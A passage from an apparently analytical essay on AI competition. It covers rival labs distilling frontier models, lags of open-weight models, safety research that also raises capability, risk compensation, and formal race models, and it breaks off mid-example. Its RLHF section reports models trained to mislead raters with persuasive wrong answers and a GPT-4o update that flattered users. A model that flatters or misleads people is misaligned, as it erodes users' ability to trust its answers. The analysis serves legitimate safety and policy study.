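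Blocking only part of the distillation may also achieve little. Epoch calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 95 percent of those, MiniMax would still have collected 5 billion. A lab can limit distillation further by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers, but it then gives up most of the sales.

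### Tools sold to competitors, and the investment that success provokes

A rival can benefit from a model without copying it. According to the agencies' advisory, MiniMax wrote, analyzed and refined its own software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The seller has more control over this kind of help than over distillation, because the help ends when the seller cuts off access, whereas a rival keeps the capabilities it has already distilled. But refusing to sell loses the seller revenue, and it achieves little if others sell a similar tool.

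As AI does more of the work of AI research, such tools become more valuable to rivals, and keeping the best ones in-house becomes a greater advantage. Epoch expects that frontier companies may pull further ahead because they can run more copies of stronger systems on their own research. Selling the tools also gives the seller feedback from users, which a competitor can't easily copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could train directly on this feedback.

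An AI advance can put competitive pressure on rivals without giving them any knowledge. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic put such pressure on OpenAI and Google, but this is hard to demonstrate. The effect on Baidu is easier to trace, because the Chinese company gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1's weights, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Investors also see from one company's revenue that a market exists, and some of the money they then invest goes to its competitors.

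The investment that a release provokes from rivals is probably the hardest channel to limit. A laboratory can release models quietly and not boast about records, though it may lose customers and recruits as a result. But it can't hide a good product from competitors who can buy it, and a publicly traded company has to disclose its revenue. Nobody has a good estimate of how much investment any one release provokes, since companies that respond to a rival were usually planning to spend heavily anyway.

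### How far behind rivals are

The time competitors take to catch up is easier to measure. Most of the measurements concern open-weight models, many of them Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds, for each major open-weight release, the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

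Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private questions.

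| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lag on private benchmarks is about twice as long as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test, or its questions may end up in the training data, so public scores probably make followers look closer than they are. The measured lag can also depend on which tests are used. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, counting from one release to the other. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used different tests and found that open models did not match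 GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has not shrunk steadily. According to SCSP, it fell from roughly 26 points on Epoch's index in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to 9 by that November. These figures are based on public releases. As Raschka notes, a leading company's real lead is longer if it finishes a model months before releasing it.

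### The frontier in November 2026

The leading companies are much closer to one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 gave it 174 on the Capabilities Index, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point lead was about four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that neither met Epoch's standard for its employees.

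The conversion to four months is rough. Epoch put the gap for open-weight models in 2026 at 8 points, or four months, which suggests that the frontier was moving at about 24 points a year. At that rate, 5 points would take two and a half months. Epoch also revises the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which differs by 3 points from the other score for the same model.

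OpenAI could not have copied Fable 5.2 and trained a new model in eight days, so it must have done nearly all the work before Fable 5.2 was released. The tie therefore doesn't show a spillover of nearly 1. The two companies read the same research, buy similar chips and spend comparable sums, so they can reach the same level at about the same time without either learning from the other.

The models also have different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. Of the newer pair, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. A close copy would probably have shared more of the original's strengths. Even so, OpenAI may have learned from earlier Claude models or from people it hired,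 and it may have worked faster because Anthropic was competing. Measuring the spillover would require knowing when OpenAI would have finished GPT-6.2 Astra if Anthropic had never built its models, which benchmark scores don't show.

### Spillover over two years

Suppose that rivals do learn from an advance and catch up at a steady rate over 8 months. Over two years, they average half the gain for the first 8 months, which is equivalent to 4 months of the full gain, and then have all of it for the remaining 16. That makes 20 months out of 24, so s is 20/24, or about 0.83. The laboratory is ahead for only the first 8 months, but the higher frontier, with any dangers it brings, lasts for the whole two years.

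The answer depends heavily on the period that matters:

| Time rivals take to match the advance | s over 6 months | s over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 months | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 16 months | 0.19 | 0.67 |

A laboratory that expects a decisive contest within six months can therefore use a much lower s than one considering the next two years, even if their rivals are equally quick. In every case s stays below 1, because these rivals only match the advance, unlike the better-equipped competitor in the first section.

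By the same arithmetic, with k = 2, doubling the time rivals take from 4 months to 8 raises the value of the advance over two years from 1.17 to 1.33, before counting hazard. If the laboratory slows rivals by withholding the model from some customers, it also loses part of its own gain. Once that loss exceeds about 6 percent, the restriction leaves the laboratory worse off and needs another justification, such as keeping a dangerous capability away from careless developers.

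### What would have happened anyway

If others would have made an advance three months later, making it now brings its hazards and benefits forward by only three months. Fable 5.2 is an extreme case. If GPT-6.2 Astra would have appeared on the same day regardless, Anthropic's release raised the public frontier about eight days early.

The laboratory's own position changes by more than three months, because if it holds back, it becomes the one that has to copy the advance. The table compares going ahead with holding back. It uses the hazard from the first section's riskiest case, h = 2.5, spread evenly over two years. It also keeps k = 2 and assumes that whoever comes second needs 8 months to match the advance.

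| When a rival would have made the advance | Value of going ahead | Added hazard | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within two years | 1.33 | 2.50 | −1.17 |
| After 18 months | 1.55 | 1.88 | −0.32 |
| After 3 months | 0.96 | 0.31 | +0.65 |

The same dangerous advance is a bad idea if nobody else is close to making it, but a good one if a rival is three months away from doing so. Amodei's premise that others will go ahead regardless rests on this reasoning.

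Two companies can each justify making an advance by saying that the other would soon make it anyway. If each expects the other to get there within three months, both proceed, and each can claim to have added only three months of danger. If both had held back, however, the advance might have come years later. The argument is sound for a company that cannot influence the others, but not for a group that could have agreed to wait.

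Small accelerations can also add up when rivals copy them. If rivals use each advance to reach the next one three months sooner, four advances put the whole field a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A laboratory that is always three months ahead, but from which rivals learn nothing, moves the frontier forward by only three months.

How soon a rival reaches a capability may depend on the leading laboratory's own work. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights came out 95 days after a proprietary model first reached the same level. That gap doesn't measure how long Moonshot would have taken without Claude. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that rest on domestic computing power, talent and data,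 and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

Suppose that Chinese developers are four months behind and American companies stop advancing. The Chinese developers would catch up in four months if they could continue at full speed on their own, or in eight if they slowed to half speed without new American models to learn from. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, an American slowdown would be safer than it looks, and American laboratories would be responsible for much of the Chinese progress they give as their reason for racing.

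## Safety research that also makes systems more capable

A model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to repair a program without touching the customer database. An agent that touches it anyway is dangerous and a bad product. A researcher who finds a way to make agents respect such limits reduces that risk, but businesses that were afraid to let agents near their data will then buy more of them, and the revenue will fund stronger models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that safety is an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent.

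Safety researchers tend to publish their methods because they want other developers to use them. Any capability gains from those methods therefore reach rivals sooner than gains from a secret training method would. Some safety work doesn't make systems more capable. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes time and money without making the model more useful to customers.

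### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method with a large effect on capability. A developer has a language model write several answers to the same question, and people pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

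In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues including Dario Amodei developed the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, and its raters preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, also used RLHF.

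Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He argued that RLHF was the simplest plausible way to align the models of the time, and that researchers needed to get it working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a model whose work people cannot judge. He thought it had sped up AI only modestly, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other developers would have turned to RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding back useful methods leads people to underestimate AI for longer and makes later progress more abrupt.

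Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Christiano underestimated the effect of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush of investment. There is evidence for both views. Google had already built a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, without reinforcement learning, so the technology did not depend on RLHF. But Google had not released LaMDA widely, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days in November 2022 because it produced convincing nonsense. RLHF may have mattered most because it made a model presentable enough to release. If so, how much it sped up the field depends on how soon another company would otherwise have released something as good, which nobody can observe.

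Other critics doubted that RLHF did much for safety. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues listed its weaknesses. One was that people approve of answers that are persuasive but wrong, so the method can teach a model to mislead them. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

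By then nearly every major developer used RLHF or a variant. Anthropic had a model judge many answers against written principles, which reduced the need for human raters. Stanford researchers found a way to train without a separate reward model, which made the method cheaper for small developers. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 also rely on reinforcement learning, but much of their skill in mathematics and programming comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. RLHF therefore accounts for only part of what reinforcement learning later added to capability.

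### Measuring the overlap

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that safety researchers should report how their methods affect general capabilities as well as safety, and should preferably choose work with no capability side effects. For example, a researcher who wants truthful models could work on honesty and on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Improving accuracy itself would advance general capabilities.

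Hendrycks later helped to measure the overlap in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which combined 12 standard capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models. *Safetywashing* then ranked the models by that score and by their results on various safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the more capable model always scored higher on safety, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score lower.

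| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
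| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By this measure, the first four safety benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They warn that a company can improve its score on such benchmarks just by training a larger model.

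These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what a particular safety method does to one model. In the paper, the Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probability estimates are, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy across different language models. It can still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Similarly, a method tested on TruthfulQA could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, but the developer would have to measure both truthfulness and capability to find out.

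The negative results are probably more useful for choosing research. If sycophancy gets worse as models improve, ordinary progress will not fix it, and safety researchers who work on it are less likely to duplicate what the industry would do anyway. However, a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, and a fix for sycophancy could still have commercial value.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring the tradeoff between safety and performance under realistic conditions, for instance by comparing systems that reason in human-readable text with systems that do not. Unlike Hendrycks and Mazeika, it welcomes designs that improve both safety and performance, and aims to make safe designs perform better so that developers give up less by choosing them. Whether a capability side effect is a drawback or an advantage depends largely on how rivals decide which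 safety methods to adopt.

### Safeguards that only careful laboratories adopt

One argument made in 2026 is that safety research without regulation can make the world more dangerous. Careful laboratories adopt the extra tests that researchers recommend, which slow their work. Reckless ones ignore the research and pull ahead. Their better models attract more investment and help build the next generation, so the gap widens until the most reckless company leads. The proposed remedy is to spend more on lobbying for rules that bind everyone.

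The effect could be noticeable even if the tests slow a laboratory only modestly. A laboratory that slows by 10 percent falls 1.2 months behind over a year, and the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

The best reply is that the argument assumes safety always reduces performance. Careless developers adopted RLHF as readily as careful ones because customers preferred the result. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modeled competing developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and found that even closely matched developers keep safety high when it reduces performance only a little, but neglect it when it reduces performance a lot. The three researchers think the second case is more likely.

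This reply applies to RLHF but not to long tests or delayed releases, where the case for regulation is strong. Regulators would still need research to decide which tests to require. The reply also raises a problem for Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule, because careless developers have little reason to use a method that doesn't improve performance. A safety researcher who avoids every capability side effect may help only the laboratories that were already careful.

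### Risk compensation

Even a safety method that every company adopts may not reduce the danger. People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as drivers may do when they wear seat belts. Economists call this risk compensation. An AI developer that trusts a new safety method might release a stronger model, or give its agents more freedom, than it would have before.

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) explore this effect among competing developers, who each choose between a safer system and a more capable one that is more likely to win. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but developers then push for higher performance because they have less to fear from it. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, says in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that this response can completely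 erode the safety benefit.

A small example, with this reference's own formulas and numbers, shows how. Two companies each choose a level of performance, C. A company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability C/S, where S stands for how much developers know about safety. Each company values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe win by its rival at v. When both have chosen as well as they can, the risk of disaster is

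(1 − v)/(3 − v).

The result does not depend on S. If v = 0.5, the risk is 20 percent however much anyone learns about safety, because the companies raise C in proportion to S. They choose C = 2 when S = 10 and C = 4 when S = 20.

The outcome changes if there is a limit to how capable the companies can make their systems, which Modeling Cooperation call the performance boundary. The table uses a limit of 3 and adds a more hostile pair of companies, which place no value on a rival's safe win (v = 0).

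| Safety knowledge (S) | Risk if C stayed at 2 | Risk when companies respond, no limit | Risk with a limit of 3 | Risk with a limit of 3, hostile companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 15 | 13% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

With the limit in place, the first gains in safety knowledge don't reduce the risk from the less hostile companies, because those companies use them to raise performance from 2 to 3. Later gains do reduce it, because the companies can't raise performance any further. The hostile companies are at the limit from the start, so every gain reduces their risk. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the full model that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, and that only the largest improvements are sure to help when companies are somewhat careful.

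In rare cases, a safety improvement raises the total risk in the full model. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins, and Modeling Cooperation think it highly unlikely in practice. They also point out that the model ignores the possibility that a safety improvement raises the limit on performance. That possibility matters for methods like RLHF. If the work that raised S from 15 to 20 in the example also raised the limit from 3 to 4, both companies would move to 4 and the risk would return to 20 percent.

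Safety work can fail to reduce the risk of catastrophe, or even increase it, without any competition between laboratories. In *Notes on Risk Compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell considers a single laboratory that weighs the benefits of capability against the chance of a catastrophe. In one of his examples, the chance of survival stays at two-thirds regardless of how much safety work outsiders do. In his main model, if the laboratory prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, as most people would, safety work reduces the chance of survival once the technology is safe enough to be worth using. This result depends on capability having no upper limit. With a limit, Trammell expects safety work to reduce the chance of survival at first and then increase it, as happened in aviation. Nobody would have died in airliners if they had remained as unsafe as the Wright brothers' prototypes, but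 further safety work eventually made each flight much less likely to crash.

Philosophers have described a related danger that can arise even if nobody deliberately takes more risks. *AI Safety* (2024) compares safety measures to the chalk that helps a climber keep her grip. The chalk lets her climb higher, so if she falls, she falls farther. Likewise, a safeguard that only postpones an AI system's first serious failure may mean that the system is more powerful when it fails. This conclusion follows if failure is certain to come later and be worse. The argument is much weaker if the safeguard might prevent the failure altogether, or if developers use the extra time to learn.

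None of these models estimates how strongly real laboratories respond. In the first section's test, with k = 2 and h = −0.5, a protective method was worth sharing while s stayed below 1.75. If competitors respond so strongly that they use up the method's whole benefit, h rises to 0 and the limit falls to 1.5. If the method also adds a hazard of 0.5 by making everyone's systems more capable, h rises to 0.5 and the limit falls to 1.25. Even then, a rival that gains exactly as much as the laboratory (s = 1) would not be a reason to withhold the method.

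### What rival countries could share

Governments sometimes share safety technology with an adversary. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for AI research with the same property.

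They consider four risks. Joint research could advance the frontier for everyone, which is a shared hazard, or help the rival more than its partner, which is a relative loss. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks. It could also let the rival commit sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table summarizes how they judge four areas of research.

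| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as proving how much computing power a training run used | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possible, if inspectors see hardware or security systems | Possible, through hidden backdoors |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Only indirectly, by bending the rules |
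| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Possible | Possible, though hard to hide | Depends on the project | High |
| Evaluations, such as tests for dangerous abilities | Mostly indirect | Possible | High for subjects such as cyberattack | Depends on access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms what a country already says about its systems, and protocols record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into their products.

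The paper bases its judgments on reasoning and historical examples, and it does not compare the benefits of the four areas. Verification may still be worth some risk, because countries that cannot check each other's training runs will find it hard to agree on a slowdown. The backdoor problem in verification is also more manageable than it looks. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

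### When safety research uses the same computers

Safety and capability research also compete for computing power, and the overlap between them affects how much is lost by moving computing power from one to the other. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. At full speed, the laboratory goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator can move computing power into safety research, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. In the main case, when all the added computing power comes from the customers' share, the safety share rises to almost 15 percent and the chance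 of catastrophe falls to about 58 percent.

The regulator has to choose fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. Gan tries 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research does nothing for capability, not knowing which possibility is true adds at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk in the main case. In the other three, a unit of computing power used for safety also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit used for capability research, and not knowing adds up to 5.9 points.

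The faster frontier causes little of that loss. With 14.5 percent of computing power in safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent with the side effect and 58.1 percent without it. But a regulator that knew about the side effect could have brought the risk down to about 53 percent. Because the side effect keeps capability research moving, the regulator can shift more computing power to safety within the same limits. By the model's formula, it could move another 2.4 percent from capability research without slowing the frontier or taking anything more from customers.

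For a single regulated laboratory, the overlap between safety and capability research makes safety easier to achieve. That may not hold when rivals copy the work. Gan's model represents the rival only as a one-year limit on delay and does not include how the rival would respond. If the rival adopted the safety method and gained the same boost to capability, the regulator could not cut the rival's research to compensate.

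Using the result would also require knowing which research has side effects, and companies do not yet track this. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

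## Whether stronger rivals make an AI race more or less dangerous

When a rival copies a laboratory's advance, the laboratory has a stronger competitor close behind and might cut its safety tests to stay in front. But a rival that was taking wild risks to catch up might become more careful once it is within reach. Both reactions belong in the shared hazard h from the first section's test, so h can rise or fall as the spillover s rises. Several models of such races differ on which reaction is larger.

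### A race with a single winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The report became a journal article in 2016, and most later models start from it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster harms every team equally.

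A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is similar to k, the weight on relative position, but it is defined by comparing a rival's success with a disaster instead of with the actor's own gain.

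Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and e = 0.8. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.6 to the laggard and losing only 0.2, so it would cut its precautions and win. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.5, where the laggard no longer gains by undercutting it. To win, the laggard would have to drop to about 0.1, which would make winning worth about 0.1, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.2). In general, the winner's safety level is the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

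Anything that narrows the gap therefore makes the race more dangerous. If the leader gives the laggard a method worth 0.2, the gap falls to 0.2, the winner's safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. But a new method usually helps its inventor too. If it adds 0.3 to the leader and 0.1 to the laggard, the gap widens to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. In this model, a leader's advance lowers the risk when s is below 1 and raises it when s is above 1, the same point at which a relative gain becomes a relative loss in Grieco's function. The model leaves out the possibility that more capable systems are more dangerous in themselves, which would add to h at any value of s.

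Sharing might also reduce enmity between the teams, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to do this. If the gift that halved the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 also halved enmity, e, from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance of disaster would stay at 50 percent. The gift makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, looked for a way to lower enmity (e) without changing the gap. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to give a large share of any enormous AI profits to good causes, so a company that loses the race loses less. Suppose every company pledges half its windfall and regards a donation to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. With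 a gap of 0.2, the winner's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a large windfall might be able to obstruct the courts.

### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what each team knows. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does. The table shows the chance of disaster in three cases, calculated from their formulas, first with two teams and then with five.

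| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 0%, 0% | 3%, 1% | 10%, 22% |

More teams usually make an AI race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. Snidal found that extra competitors make private deals easier, but in an AI race they mostly make everyone less careful. The exception is when teams know only their own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

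In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, the better performer is more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88 percent chance when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

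Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close. In the paper's main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Decisiveness is lower early in a race, when luck still decides a lot, than late, when everyone knows which methods work, so a laboratory that reveals a narrow lead does more harm late in the race.

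Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. But in October 1957 the Sputnik launch showed the Americans that they were in a close race they had not taken seriously, and they sped up a delayed satellite program. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, and building missiles quickly is not quite the same as building them carelessly.

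In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, as they would if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. The race then becomes more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version probably describes AI better than the original, since companies that trail the frontier still release powerful models.

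### Laggards with little to lose

In the original model, a laggard cannot win once the leader has adjusted its safety level, but if luck can decide the race, a laggard may gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of two states making choices over time, a larger gap between the states raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The low-enmity result agrees with that of Armstrong and colleagues.

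High enmity can reverse the effect, as a simple calculation (not taken from either paper) shows. Suppose a company far behind a careful leader has a 5 percent chance of winning if it is careful and a 30 percent chance if it rushes, and half of all rushed wins end in disaster. With e = 0.9, being careful is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 and rushing is worth 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, so the company rushes, creating a 15 percent chance of disaster. With e = 0.4, it would be careful.

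Suppose the leader helps the laggard, which can then win 30 percent of the time with care and 50 percent of the time by rushing. Even with e = 0.9, being careful is worth 0.37 to the laggard and rushing only 0.30, because rushing now less than doubles its chance of winning, where before it multiplied that chance by six. The help therefore removes the 15 percent risk of disaster, provided that the leader stays careful. But the leader now wins 70 percent of the time, so the help would increase the total risk if the closer race led the leader to accept more than about a 21 percent chance of disaster when it wins.

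In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave when they fall behind in a technology race. They matched online participants in pairs, with each participant playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. Each player earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

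The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone farther won 100 units of the game's currency. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

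The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60 percent, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

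The result about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one statistical model (p = 0.048). In a second model, which left out each participant's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Overall, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe is faster. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their gamble endangers everyone. It gives a little support to the idea that competitors gamble when they fall behind, and rather more to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the other.

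### Companies that can watch each other and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race between two firms that earn profits continuously, observe each other and can change speed at any time. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits forever. A firm can stay exactly on the threshold, where there is no risk, by developing at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

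Before any disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

For a worked example, let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, with a discount rate of 0.3 a year. Disaster occurs at a constant rate of λ a year whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. The firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year.

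If both firms pace, each gains half a unit of capability a year, and profits grow at (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.1 a year. After discounting, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 to each firm. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the risk of disaster, λ, adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ). Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing once λ is above 0.1, which is roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster per year of racing.

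They may still race. Let λ be 0.2, so that joint racing is worth 3.3, and suppose for a moment that each firm has to choose one speed forever. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

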